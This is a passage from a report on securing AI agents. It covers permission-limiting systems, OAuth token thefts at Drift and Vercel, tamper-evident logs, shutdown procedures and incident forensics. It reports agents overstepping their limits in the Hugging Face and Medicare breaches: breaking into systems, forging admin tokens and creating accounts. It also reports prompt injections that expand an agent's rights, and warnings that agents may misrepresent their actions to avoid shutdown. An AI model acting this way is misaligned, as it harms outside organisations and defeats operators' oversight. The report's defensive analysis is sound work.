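An automatic policy update must not allow any call that the previous policy blocked. Suppose the payments agent may initially create drafts of up to €5,000 to any account in the supplier records. Once it has matched an invoice to an order, an update can restrict the next draft to that supplier and €4,200. If hidden instructions in an invoice lead the policy-writing model to propose a new account, the solver detects that the update would expand the agent's permissions and holds it for approval.

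The main tests used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. They assumed a careless user who approves every expansion.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Shi and colleagues report that, when not under attack, agents completed as many tasks as before or slightly fewer. With a cruder defence, which removes whole tools and ignores the values in tool calls, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded.

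With the careless user, who approves every expansion, the solver blocks nothing, so the protection in these results comes from a language model that usually doesn't propose bad rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, warning that malicious text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax restrictions. To get the solver's guarantee, a company has to refuse some expansions. Refusing all of them made attacks even rarer in the tests, but an agent that needs another tool halfway through a task will then fail, as the payments agent would have with the invoice that lacked an order number.

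On AgentDojo, the team also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. Much of what the payments agent reads is sensitive, so the company would need rules for the agent's read-only tools too.

### MiniScope: inferring the smallest scope

*MiniScope* (Zhu et al., 2025) limits an agent's permissions without having a language model write the policy. It works out which permissions include others, then selects a small set that covers the calls in the agent's plan. It then asks the user for approval, roughly as a phone asks whether an app may use the camera. On synthetic tasks based on ten popular applications, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time and granted fewer permissions than a baseline in which a language model chose them.

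When two sets of permissions tie for smallest, MiniScope chooses between them by giving each permission a weight and favoring lower weights. Poorly set weights can therefore lead to poor choices. If the company gave mail access a low weight, MiniScope would select permission to search the manager's old mail over permission to check the warehouse's records. MiniScope also relies on the scopes that services offer, so it can't narrow mail access if the provider's narrowest scope is "read all mail".

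### CapScope: a ceiling outside the model

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that fixes a coding agent's maximum rights before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. A language model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software checks this prediction and stores it where the agent can't change it, so text that the agent reads later can't expand its maximum rights.

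Each sub-agent then gets only part of those rights. In the paper's example, one sub-agent runs tests and another edits code. A planted file adds a plausible notice to the test output to replace a security key in the code. The sub-agent running the tests may believe the notice, but it has permission only to run tests. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the edit, because the task requires editing code.

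The experiment used five repair tasks, with malicious text planted in five kinds of place, under four sets of access rules. Each combination was run three times, giving 75 runs for each set of rules. The injected action took effect in 33 to 47 runs under the three ordinary sets and in three under CapScope. CapScope completed 68 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 for the others. With only five different tasks, a difference of at most four repairs could easily be chance, and the prediction may be wrong more often on messier work.

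Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an injected instruction can still make a sub-agent misuse a right it properly holds. CapScope also doesn't keep data confidential, since an agent permitted to read a file and write elsewhere can copy the contents there. For the payments agent, the same design would give one sub-agent the mailbox and another the right to create drafts. As with CaMeL's plan, the ceiling would have to allow searches of older mail from the start. The user could approve an extra right during the task, but the researchers switched this option off for their tests.

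### Authority that changes with the evidence

A permission that was reasonable when the company granted it may be unreasonable a week later, even if nobody has changed the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's rights to the evidence that justified them. The person or organisation in charge sets the maximum rights. Within that limit, the agent loses rights when the evidence for them stops applying and can regain them when new evidence arrives.

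For instance, the payments company might let its agent release payments under €1,000 because the agent made no errors on 500 test invoices. If the provider then replaced the model, the company would be running an agent it hadn't tested, so the limit would fall to zero until the company repeated the tests.

The proposal also handles outdated approvals. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets an order approved under version 41 of its authority and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the order because its version is out of date, and the agent has to request authorization again. This resembles the barrier that Zhu and Wang add for revoked rights, but it applies here even though no right has been revoked.

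This method has the weakest test results of those here. Shajari checked that the software followed its rules in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, but did not measure how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate tasks it delays. Somebody also has to record which evidence depends on which conditions. If the payments company forgot to record that its 500 test invoices depended on the model, the agent would keep its limit after the model was replaced.

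### Human approval

Most of these methods leave the difficult cases to a person. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. If the accounts manager had to approve all 200 payments an hour, they would have 18 seconds for each and no time for other work. At 20 an hour, they could spend three minutes on each, enough to look up an order.

The better designs therefore rarely require human approval. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. When a human reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, and removed inappropriate rules, no attack succeeded. The experiment doesn't show whether an accounts manager would review requests as attentively after months of harmless ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such methods by the attacks they stop, the legitimate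 actions they block (false denials) and the burden they place on users.

A company can check whether managers read the payments they approve by occasionally inserting a false draft that can't be released and recording whether the manager rejects it. This is more informative than the approval rate, which can be high even when managers read carefully. If one payment in 200 is fraudulent, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% and a reviewer who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

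The harm from a mistaken approval also depends on what the person approves. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a confirmation that either permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. If the manager wrongly approves one payment, the company loses at most that amount, but an agent wrongly given a new right can use it repeatedly without asking again. Approval requests should therefore cover a single action by default.

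Agents should not be able to exceed some limits even with human approval. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Token Security and reported by The Paypers, 38% of respondents said they require human approval when an agent exceeds its defined scope, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. The payments agent can reasonably ask the manager about an unusually large invoice, but the payment system should refuse outright a request to change a supplier's bank details.

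## Access held by third-party AI tools

The payments company can limit its own agent through its systems, but has far less control over AI tools that other companies run. Suppose the accounts manager signs up for an outside assistant to prepare slides for a supplier meeting. The manager logs in with a work account, lets the assistant read mail, files and the calendar, and stops using it after the meeting. A year later, the assistant's vendor may still hold a working refresh token. Anyone who breaks into the vendor could use it to read the manager's mail.

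A third-party AI tool's access is a standing grant, a token that the tool keeps after the user stops using it. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) explains that these grants are useful to thieves because they work without the user's password, usually survive a password change, and are rarely reviewed after the user first consents.

### Why AI tools collect broad access

A program that copies meetings into a project planner needs to read only one calendar. An AI assistant that works across mail, files and calendars asks for access to all of them at the start, because its developer doesn't know what users will request. It may also work while the user is away, so the vendor keeps refresh tokens on its own servers. Arcade's *Vercel Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* (2026) describes the result as a vault of tokens, where one break-in can harm many users. Arcade sells a competing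 way to store agents' tokens, but its account of why tokens accumulate is convincing.

How far a grant reaches also depends on who gave it. The security blog ad-cloud-sec explains that when an AI connector acts for a user in Microsoft 365, it can do only what both the consented scopes and the user's own rights allow. If S is the set of actions in the scopes and R the user's rights, the connector's access is S ∩ R. For an ordinary employee, that may be one mailbox and one set of files. If an administrator approves the same scopes, R is much larger, and so is the connector's access. Someone who steals every token from a vendor gets the access of all its users combined:

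(S₁ ∩ R₁) ∪ (S₂ ∩ R₂) ∪ … ∪ (Sₙ ∩ Rₙ)

AI vendors also hold other secrets. In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, may have exposed 1.4% of users' keys for AI providers (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). A month later, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that intruders at an AI supplier reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces in Notion, a note-taking service.

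### Salesloft Drift

Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support requests. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google Threat Intelligence's report, describe how thieves used these tokens in August 2025. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* covers what Salesloft later disclosed about the earlier stages. The theft ran as follows:

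1. Between March and June, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it stored code. They downloaded code and added a guest user. Salesloft didn't explain how they got in, so it's unclear which control would have kept them out, but an alert for new guest users could have exposed them months before the thefts.
2. They reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft didn't explain this step either. Storing the tokens where no credential from the development systems could open them would have blocked one likely route.
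3. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts. A customer could have stopped this by accepting Drift's token only from Drift's own network addresses.
4. They exported large volumes of records. Narrower permissions would have limited this, since a website chat tool hardly needs to export the text of every support request.
5. They searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Removing credentials from support requests as they arrived would have left little to find.

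Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its own breach. The intruders first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent hours on 14 August studying how its support system worked. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. A person responding to an alarm about the export would have been too late to stop it, but an alarm on the first login from an unfamiliar address would have given Cloudflare more than four days to act.

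Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim. It searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The usual victim count is 700. According to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025), Google said it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which doesn't mean that 700 thefts were confirmed.

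The best evidence for restricting the IP addresses that can use a token comes from Okta, which used Drift. In *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Okta's security team reports failed attempts to enter the company's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. Salesforce refused the token because the request came from an unapproved address. Okta sells identity products and is reporting on itself, but the failed attempts matched the technical traces that Google had published. Both companies faced thieves with a valid Drift token for their Salesforce accounts, and at Okta the address restriction stopped them.

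Salesloft at first indicated that the thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, had received no notice that it was affected, but it checked its use of Drift and found one exposed mailbox.

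### Vercel and Context.ai

In the Drift case, companies had deliberately connected a supplier's product. An intruder reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, through Context.ai, an AI company with which Vercel had no contract. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents could act in users' other applications.

Vercel (2026) and Context.ai both published statements on 19 April 2026, and Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. The chain had five steps.

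| Step | Who established it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole logins, around February | Outside researchers and journalists, according to Trend Micro | Work computers that block unapproved downloads |
| The intruder entered Context.ai's Amazon environment and took users' OAuth tokens, in March | Context.ai, which calls the token theft likely | Deleting tokens for users who have stopped using the product |
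| The intruder took over a Vercel employee's Google account | Vercel; the stolen token and its broad permissions come from Context.ai | Administrator approval before staff connect outside tools |
| The intruder entered the employee's Vercel account and then internal systems | Vercel, which hasn't disclosed the method | Unclear without the method |
| The intruder read some customers' environment variables | Vercel | Storing every secret so that nobody can read it back |

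Environment variables are settings that a hosting service passes to a customer's program when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which stops anyone from reading it later. The intruder obtained variables without that mark. As in the Drift case, the intruder got keys to other companies' systems, which is why Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the case a double supply chain attack.

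Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that the Vercel employee granted "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. Context.ai had an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't address them. But Vercel confirms that the attack began with an AI tool its employee used, so stricter rules on such tools would probably have helped, whatever the permissions were.

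Context.ai found and stopped the intrusion in March and informed one customer it had identified as affected, but it learned of the likely token theft only in April, from Vercel's information and further investigation. If it had assumed in March that every stored token was stolen and revoked them all, it might have cut the intruder off earlier. Whether that would have protected Vercel depends on when in March the intruder first used the token.

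Other claims about the case have less support. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered supposed Vercel data for sale, but Trend Micro rates the claim as unverified and notes that known members of the group denied involvement. One customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, OpenAI warned them of a leaked key that had supposedly never existed outside Vercel. This is a single report, and it doesn't show when Vercel learned of the incident.

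Trend Micro also corrected its analysis, which had originally dated the initial compromise to June 2024 and overstated how many customers' secrets were exposed. In the corrected version, Trend Micro still describes the exposed variables as unencrypted in storage. This conflicts with Vercel's account that the intruder decrypted them, and with a statement by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, that Trend Micro cites. Vercel's account is more credible because Vercel knows its own storage system. The difference hardly matters to affected customers, since the intruder could read the values either way.

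### Whether these were AI security failures

In both cases, the thieves took valid tokens from a vendor's servers and used them from their own machines. They could have done the same if the products had contained no language model, and neither case involved prompt injection, a poisoned model or an agent that misbehaved. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the Drift thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which is accurate about the product but misleading about the method.

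Similar thefts happened before AI agents were common. Arcade compares the Vercel case to a 2022 incident in which thieves used GitHub tokens issued to Heroku and Travis CI, two services for software developers. Okta's *A leap forward in token security* (2023), which probably refers to the same thefts, mentions dozens of affected organisations. Thieves also still target vendors outside AI. In October 2025, thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used them against Salesforce customers in the same way.

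AI contributed to the Vercel breach, because an office assistant that can act across many applications has a reason to request broad access. An employee could also sign up without involving anyone who would have questioned the request. The Drift case is weak evidence for this argument, because an ordinary website chat program that saved its conversations in Salesforce would have needed much the same connection.

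Rauch strongly suspects that AI helped the Vercel intruder work faster, citing the intruder's speed and knowledge of Vercel's systems. The company's bulletin mentions the speed and knowledge but not AI, and skilled people with scripts can also work quickly.

In this report's terms, both breaches are mainly identity and access management problems. A company that responded by testing its models for prompt injection would leave the stolen tokens working. AI makes this old problem larger, though, because each new assistant that employees try can leave another vendor storing a token that grants broad access.

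### Managing outside tools' access

A company can't revoke grants it doesn't know about, so the work starts with an inventory. An administrator can export a list of the outside applications connected to employees' Google or Microsoft accounts, with each one's scopes, users and date of last use. Trend Micro recommends revoking any application unused for 90 days. By following that advice, the payments company would have removed the manager's slide assistant nine months before the imagined break-in.

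Such an export misses tools that connect in other ways. CyberScoop reported that after the Drift thefts, Salesloft replaced the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Bold Security's *Account confusion risk in Claude Connectors allows corporate data exfiltration* says that security teams rarely see the connections between AI tools and company systems, or the data that passes through them. Bold Security sells security software, but the fact that Elastic had to find the mailbox itself suggests the problem is real. The inventory should also cover API keys, browser extensions and connections set up inside each business application.

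Requiring administrator consent stops new grants from accumulating unseen. An administrator would review the manager's request for the slide assistant, and could approve access to selected files but refuse access to the mailbox. Slow approval, like a strict agent registry, can push employees towards tools the company can't see, so a sensible compromise is to approve narrow requests automatically and review only requests for mail, shared files or administrative rights. Administrators shouldn't connect outside tools through their own privileged accounts, because the tool could then reach everything the administrator can.

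Token binding makes a stolen token useless on another machine. Mutual TLS can do this, and so can an OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession):

1. The vendor's software generates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it requests a token.
2. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. For every call, the software signs a short statement with the address it is calling and the time.
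4. The service refuses the token if the signature is missing or doesn't match.

The Drift thieves copied tokens and used them from rented servers and the anonymity network Tor. Binding the tokens to private keys would have stopped them unless they had also copied the keys, so binding adds little protection when a vendor stores tokens and keys together. An intruder who can run programs on the vendor's machines could also get past binding and address limits by sending requests from those machines.

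Customers can't add these protections alone. The vendor has to support binding or publish its network addresses, and the service that receives the token has to enforce the restriction. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Drift and Gainsight had published their address ranges before the thefts, and Salesforce let customers restrict access to connections from those ranges. So any affected customer could have set the same limit as Okta, at least for Salesforce. But Okta found that many other services offer no such setting, and its own restrictions took significant effort to configure.

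When prevention fails, the company has to cut off access quickly, so it should practise this beforehand. In a drill, the payments company could choose one connected tool, revoke its tokens and keys, confirm that the old ones no longer work, and record how long this took and which business processes stopped. Cloudflare's actual response was much broader. It disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce, reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, and began replacing those secrets weekly.

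Drills also reveal steps that are easy to forget. On Vercel, a running application keeps its old key until the customer redeploys it, so changing the stored value isn't enough. Similarly, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* warns that revoking a stolen login session leaves the malware on the employee's computer, where it can steal the next one.

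A company should review a tool's vendor before connecting the tool. A reviewer could ask where the vendor stores tokens, whether it requests separate permissions for each function, when it deletes unused grants, and how soon it would report a suspected theft. Many companies ask such questions only when they sign a contract, and Vercel had no contract with Context.ai. Trend Micro therefore recommends treating every OAuth grant as a vendor relationship. A company with hundreds of connected tools can't examine them all closely, so it should start with those that can read mail or hold an administrator's grant, even if it pays little for them.

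## Tracing, stopping and investigating an agent's actions

When a payment goes wrong, the company has to find out whether a thief used a stolen token, the agent acted on a misleading invoice or the accounts manager made a mistake. Accountability means being able to say which agent acted, for whom, under what authority and on what input. It helps the company and its supplier agree on the facts, but doesn't settle who bears the loss.

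### A log record for one payment

A full record of the draft payment for the €4,200 invoice might look like this, with the cryptographic fingerprints shortened:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:02:11Z",
  "run": "run-0412",
  "agent": "payments-agent",
  "process": "copy-03",
  "model": "rented-model-2026-11",
  "instructions": "version-37",
  "acting_for": "accounts-manager",
  "token": "token-81c2",
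  "scope": "drafts:create",
  "inputs": [
    { "email": "msg-20931", "fingerprint": "9f2c..." },
    { "order": "order-7716" },
    { "email": "msg-18044", "fingerprint": "c05b..." }
  ],
  "action": "create draft",
  "amount": "EUR 4200.00",
  "account": "supplier-118, account on file",
  "result": "draft-5530 created",
  "previous_hash": "b71e...",
  "hash": "4ad0..."
}
```

The second email is the delivery note that the agent found in older mail. A later record would show the manager releasing draft-5530.

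No single system has all of this information. The payment system receives the token, including its actor field, and the requested action. Only the program around the model can record which emails and orders the model had read. A log service has to join the records from both, so every system should store the same run number.

An investigator can answer all four questions from the record because the agent has its own identity and a delegated token. With other arrangements, the record lacks some of the answers.

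| Question | Own identity and delegated token | Manager's login | Key shared by ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The payments agent, copy 3 | No answer: the log shows only the manager | One of ten |
| For whom? | The accounts manager | The manager, even if nobody asked for the payment | No answer |
| Under what authority? | A token for creating drafts | All the manager's rights | The combined rights of ten agents |
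| On what input? | Two emails and one order | Unclear, because nothing links the payment to a run | Unclear, for the same reason |

Using the manager's login is more dangerous than sharing a key, because the log looks complete. With a shared key, an investigator at least knows that a name is missing, and may be able to narrow down the ten agents by network address or by when each was running.

Errors are harder to trace when several agents work together. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, several agents approve a payment together and the outcome is wrong. Each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component caused the error. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, but they also warn that agents' logs become very large and repetitive. Storing a fingerprint of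 each email saves space, but the company still has to keep the email itself, because the fingerprint only proves that a saved email is the one the agent read.

### Tamper-evident logs

A fraudster who can edit the log can remove the evidence. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by linking each record to the one before it. If rᵢ is the content of record i and H is a function that computes a fingerprint, the record's hash is

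hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If somebody changes the account number in record 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in record 501. To hide the edit, the fraudster would have to recompute every later hash.

Someone with full control of the log could do that, or delete the last hundred records. The company therefore needs to copy the latest hash at regular intervals to a system that the log's administrators don't control. With hourly copies, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour unnoticed. The chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, or an action that no system recorded.

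Agents should have no write access to these logs, because anyone who hijacks an agent could use that access to cover up the attack. The patching agent described earlier deleted firewall logs because an employee asked it to. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents from the logs and holding any request to delete records until a human approves it.

The system still has to record what the model read. The program around the model can send that information to a separate collector that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. An agent that can run commands on its own machine might interfere with that program, so the payment system and the mail provider should also keep their own records.

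### The model's account of its reasons

An investigator could also ask the agent why it chose a fraudster's account. The model would give a fluent answer, but it has no stored record of its earlier calculations, so it generates the explanation from the text currently in its input. If that text includes the log, the answer may just summarise the log, and if it includes the malicious invoice, the hidden instructions may influence the answer too. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

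Reasoning the model wrote before it acted is more useful, because the later steps built on it, but it can still leave out what drove the decision. An investigator can use the reasoning to decide where to look, then check each point against systems the agent couldn't alter. The agencies similarly recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

### Stopping an agent

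Ending the agent's process is only one part of stopping it. For the payments agent, a full shutdown would run roughly as follows:

1. Block the agent's identity at the payment system, the order database and the mail service. This works from the next request, whatever tokens the agent holds.
2. Revoke its refresh tokens and the manager's consent, and remove its workload registration, so that it can't obtain new credentials.
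3. Freeze the process, copy its memory for the investigation, then end it along with any open login sessions. Switch off the scheduler that would otherwise start the agent again.
4. Use the delegation records to find its sub-agents, and stop them and any tasks waiting in queues.
5. Undo what can be undone: cancel drafts, restore changed records and ask the bank to recall payments.

In the third step, copying the memory takes time, but ending the process first destroys the text the model was working from. Blocking the agent at the services beforehand gives the responders time to make the copy.

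Some actions can't be reversed, such as emailing confidential prices to an outsider. If a false note in the agent's memory caused the fault, restarting the agent may bring the fault back. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that operators can return an agent to a known good state.

#### Why a token can outlive the shutdown

Many access tokens are self-contained, so the payment system checks the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the authorization server that issued the token. This is fast, but the payment system can't tell from this check whether the token has been revoked.

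Suppose the agent receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and the manager orders a shutdown at 10:05. An engineer ends the process and revokes everything at the authorization server. If a sub-agent or a thief has a copy of the token, the payment system will still accept it until 11:00. The wide limits in the earlier blast-radius calculation allow 200 payments an hour of up to €5,000 each, so whoever holds the copy could make 183 payments worth up to €915,000 in the remaining 55 minutes. With a five-minute token, they could make at most 16 payments worth up to €80,000.

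The payment system could instead check the token with the authorization server on every call, which is called introspection in OAuth. Revocation then takes effect immediately, but every call takes longer, and no payments go through when the authorization server is down. That seems worth it for releasing money, but a short token lifetime is probably enough for reading orders.

### The Hugging Face breach

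In July 2026, OpenAI was testing, with some safeguards switched off, how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face to find the test's solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

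| Date | Who noticed | From what record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert about scanning inside its research network | Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | An alert after an internal service failed, then an unauthorised account on it | Took the service offline; testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Activity on its own infrastructure | Contained the intrusion and disclosed it |
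| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | Opened an investigation |
| 20 July | Both | The same stolen credentials in both companies' evidence | OpenAI stopped the test |

OpenAI's tools raised two alerts before the breach, so the failure in June was more in judgement than in detection. Network scanning looks normal during a hacking test, and the on-call staff treated it as normal. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

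In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which gives the team too much credit. According to the technical report, the 19 July alert came from separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the breach. While following it up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that it had found the same account and one of OpenAI's hostnames in its own investigation. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI didn't notice for a week, which fits these dates.

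The agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI disclosed this on 28 July and said it would continue to notify the services' owners. The services' logs would show the agents' activity as that of the genuine account holders. Read-only access is especially hard to spot because it changes no files.

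#### Nine days to shut everything down

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. They also blocked the test from running. By 23 July, staff reported that all work using that family of research models had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI halted training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which staff had found only later, showing that a company needs a complete inventory of its models to stop them all.

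Revoking tokens would not have been enough either, because the agents had obtained a key for signing administrator tokens and could forge new ones. In such a case, responders have to replace the signing key, which invalidates every token it signed.

OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent, workload or task. It has also reversed the default that failed in June, and now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

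### The Medicare breach

The second incident happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in parliament:

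- 19 June: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: staff find the email in a daily check of the mailbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
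- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the flaw with help from its penetration testers.

The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September too, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026). The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator found out around 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

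News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident in its own records and another 29 to report it. The last nine days were due to the government's slow handling of OpenAI's email. A direct call to the Australian Signals Directorate could have saved most of those nine days. The 29-day delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already had the facts. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and concedes that the company should have responded better.

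The published timeline gives no sign that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the email. The discovery came from OpenAI's own records, which is unusual because a criminal intruder would not have reported it. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, and ministers described the impact as relatively minor. The reliability of the finding about patient records depends on how completely OpenAI had logged the run. The forensic investigation that Albanese announced can check it against evidence from the server. For example, the agent created a small test file there, and if the file or a backup survives, its timestamp would provide evidence independent of OpenAI.

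The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, examines AI companies' reporting obligations and the government's own escalation procedures.

### The investigator's work

AI forensics means reconstructing what an agent did, and why, from the evidence it left. Much of it is ordinary digital forensics. An investigator preserves the logs and storage before anyone cleans up, then aligns the timestamps from every system to one clock. Even the date of the Medicare breach depends on the time zone. It happened early in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, but some reports give 18 June because it was still the previous day in the United States.

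The Hugging Face intrusion involved an unusually large number of actions, roughly 17,600 over five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Reading them at one minute each would take a person more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used open-source models to help reconstruct the intrusion. An investigator who does this should check the important findings against the raw logs, since the models can make mistakes.

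The strongest evidence is matching records from separate organisations. OpenAI and Hugging Face had independently found the same credentials, so the link between OpenAI and the breach at Hugging Face didn't depend on either company's interpretation.

Investigators need experiments to find out why an agent acted as it did. Suppose the payments agent drafted a payment to a fraudster after reading an invoice with hidden text. The investigator can rebuild the agent in an isolated environment with a simulated payment system, using the saved inputs and the same versions of the model and instructions. Because the model's output varies, the investigator needs to run the agent many times, both with and without the hidden text. If the agent drafts the payment in 30 of 100 runs with the text and in none of 100 runs without it, the text is very probably the cause. The test is impossible if the provider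 has withdrawn that version of the model or if nobody saved the invoice.

OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale, building a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the stripped-down test setup contributed a great deal to the breach, though OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer. OpenAI also arranged for the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently.

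A technical cause rarely explains an incident fully. The Five Eyes agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for examining how people, rules and software together allowed an accident. Investigators applying it to the Hugging Face breach would ask what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, who had the authority to stop the test, and why leaders responsible for incidents didn't learn how much the agents were communicating.

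### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout the systems' lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and check how it operates in use. Other articles require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That period would have covered the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

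The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU agreed to postpone it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't require other systems to record whom an agent acted for or which token it used, and it doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. So a system could keep the required logs and still leave some of the four accountability questions unanswered. The payments agent probably isn't high-risk, because paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses. In that case, its owner would have to keep good logs for the company's own sake, not because Article 12 requires them.

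Reporting an incident is a separate duty. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, whereas Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious ones to the EU's AI Office. Fortune gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. Those deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, while Article 55 itself requires reporting "without undue delay". Because these reports go to the AI Office, Services Australia would not have learned from one, even if it had been filed on time, that an agent had been inside its portal.

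## Jobs, skills and training

The payments company needs somebody to limit what its agent can do, issue the agent's identity and, after a bad payment, reconstruct what the agent did. AI skills appear in security job adverts about twice as often as they did a year earlier. But the published figures mostly count people who secure agents together with people who use AI in ordinary security work, so individual adverts are a better guide to what securing agents requires.

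### Job postings in the G7 countries

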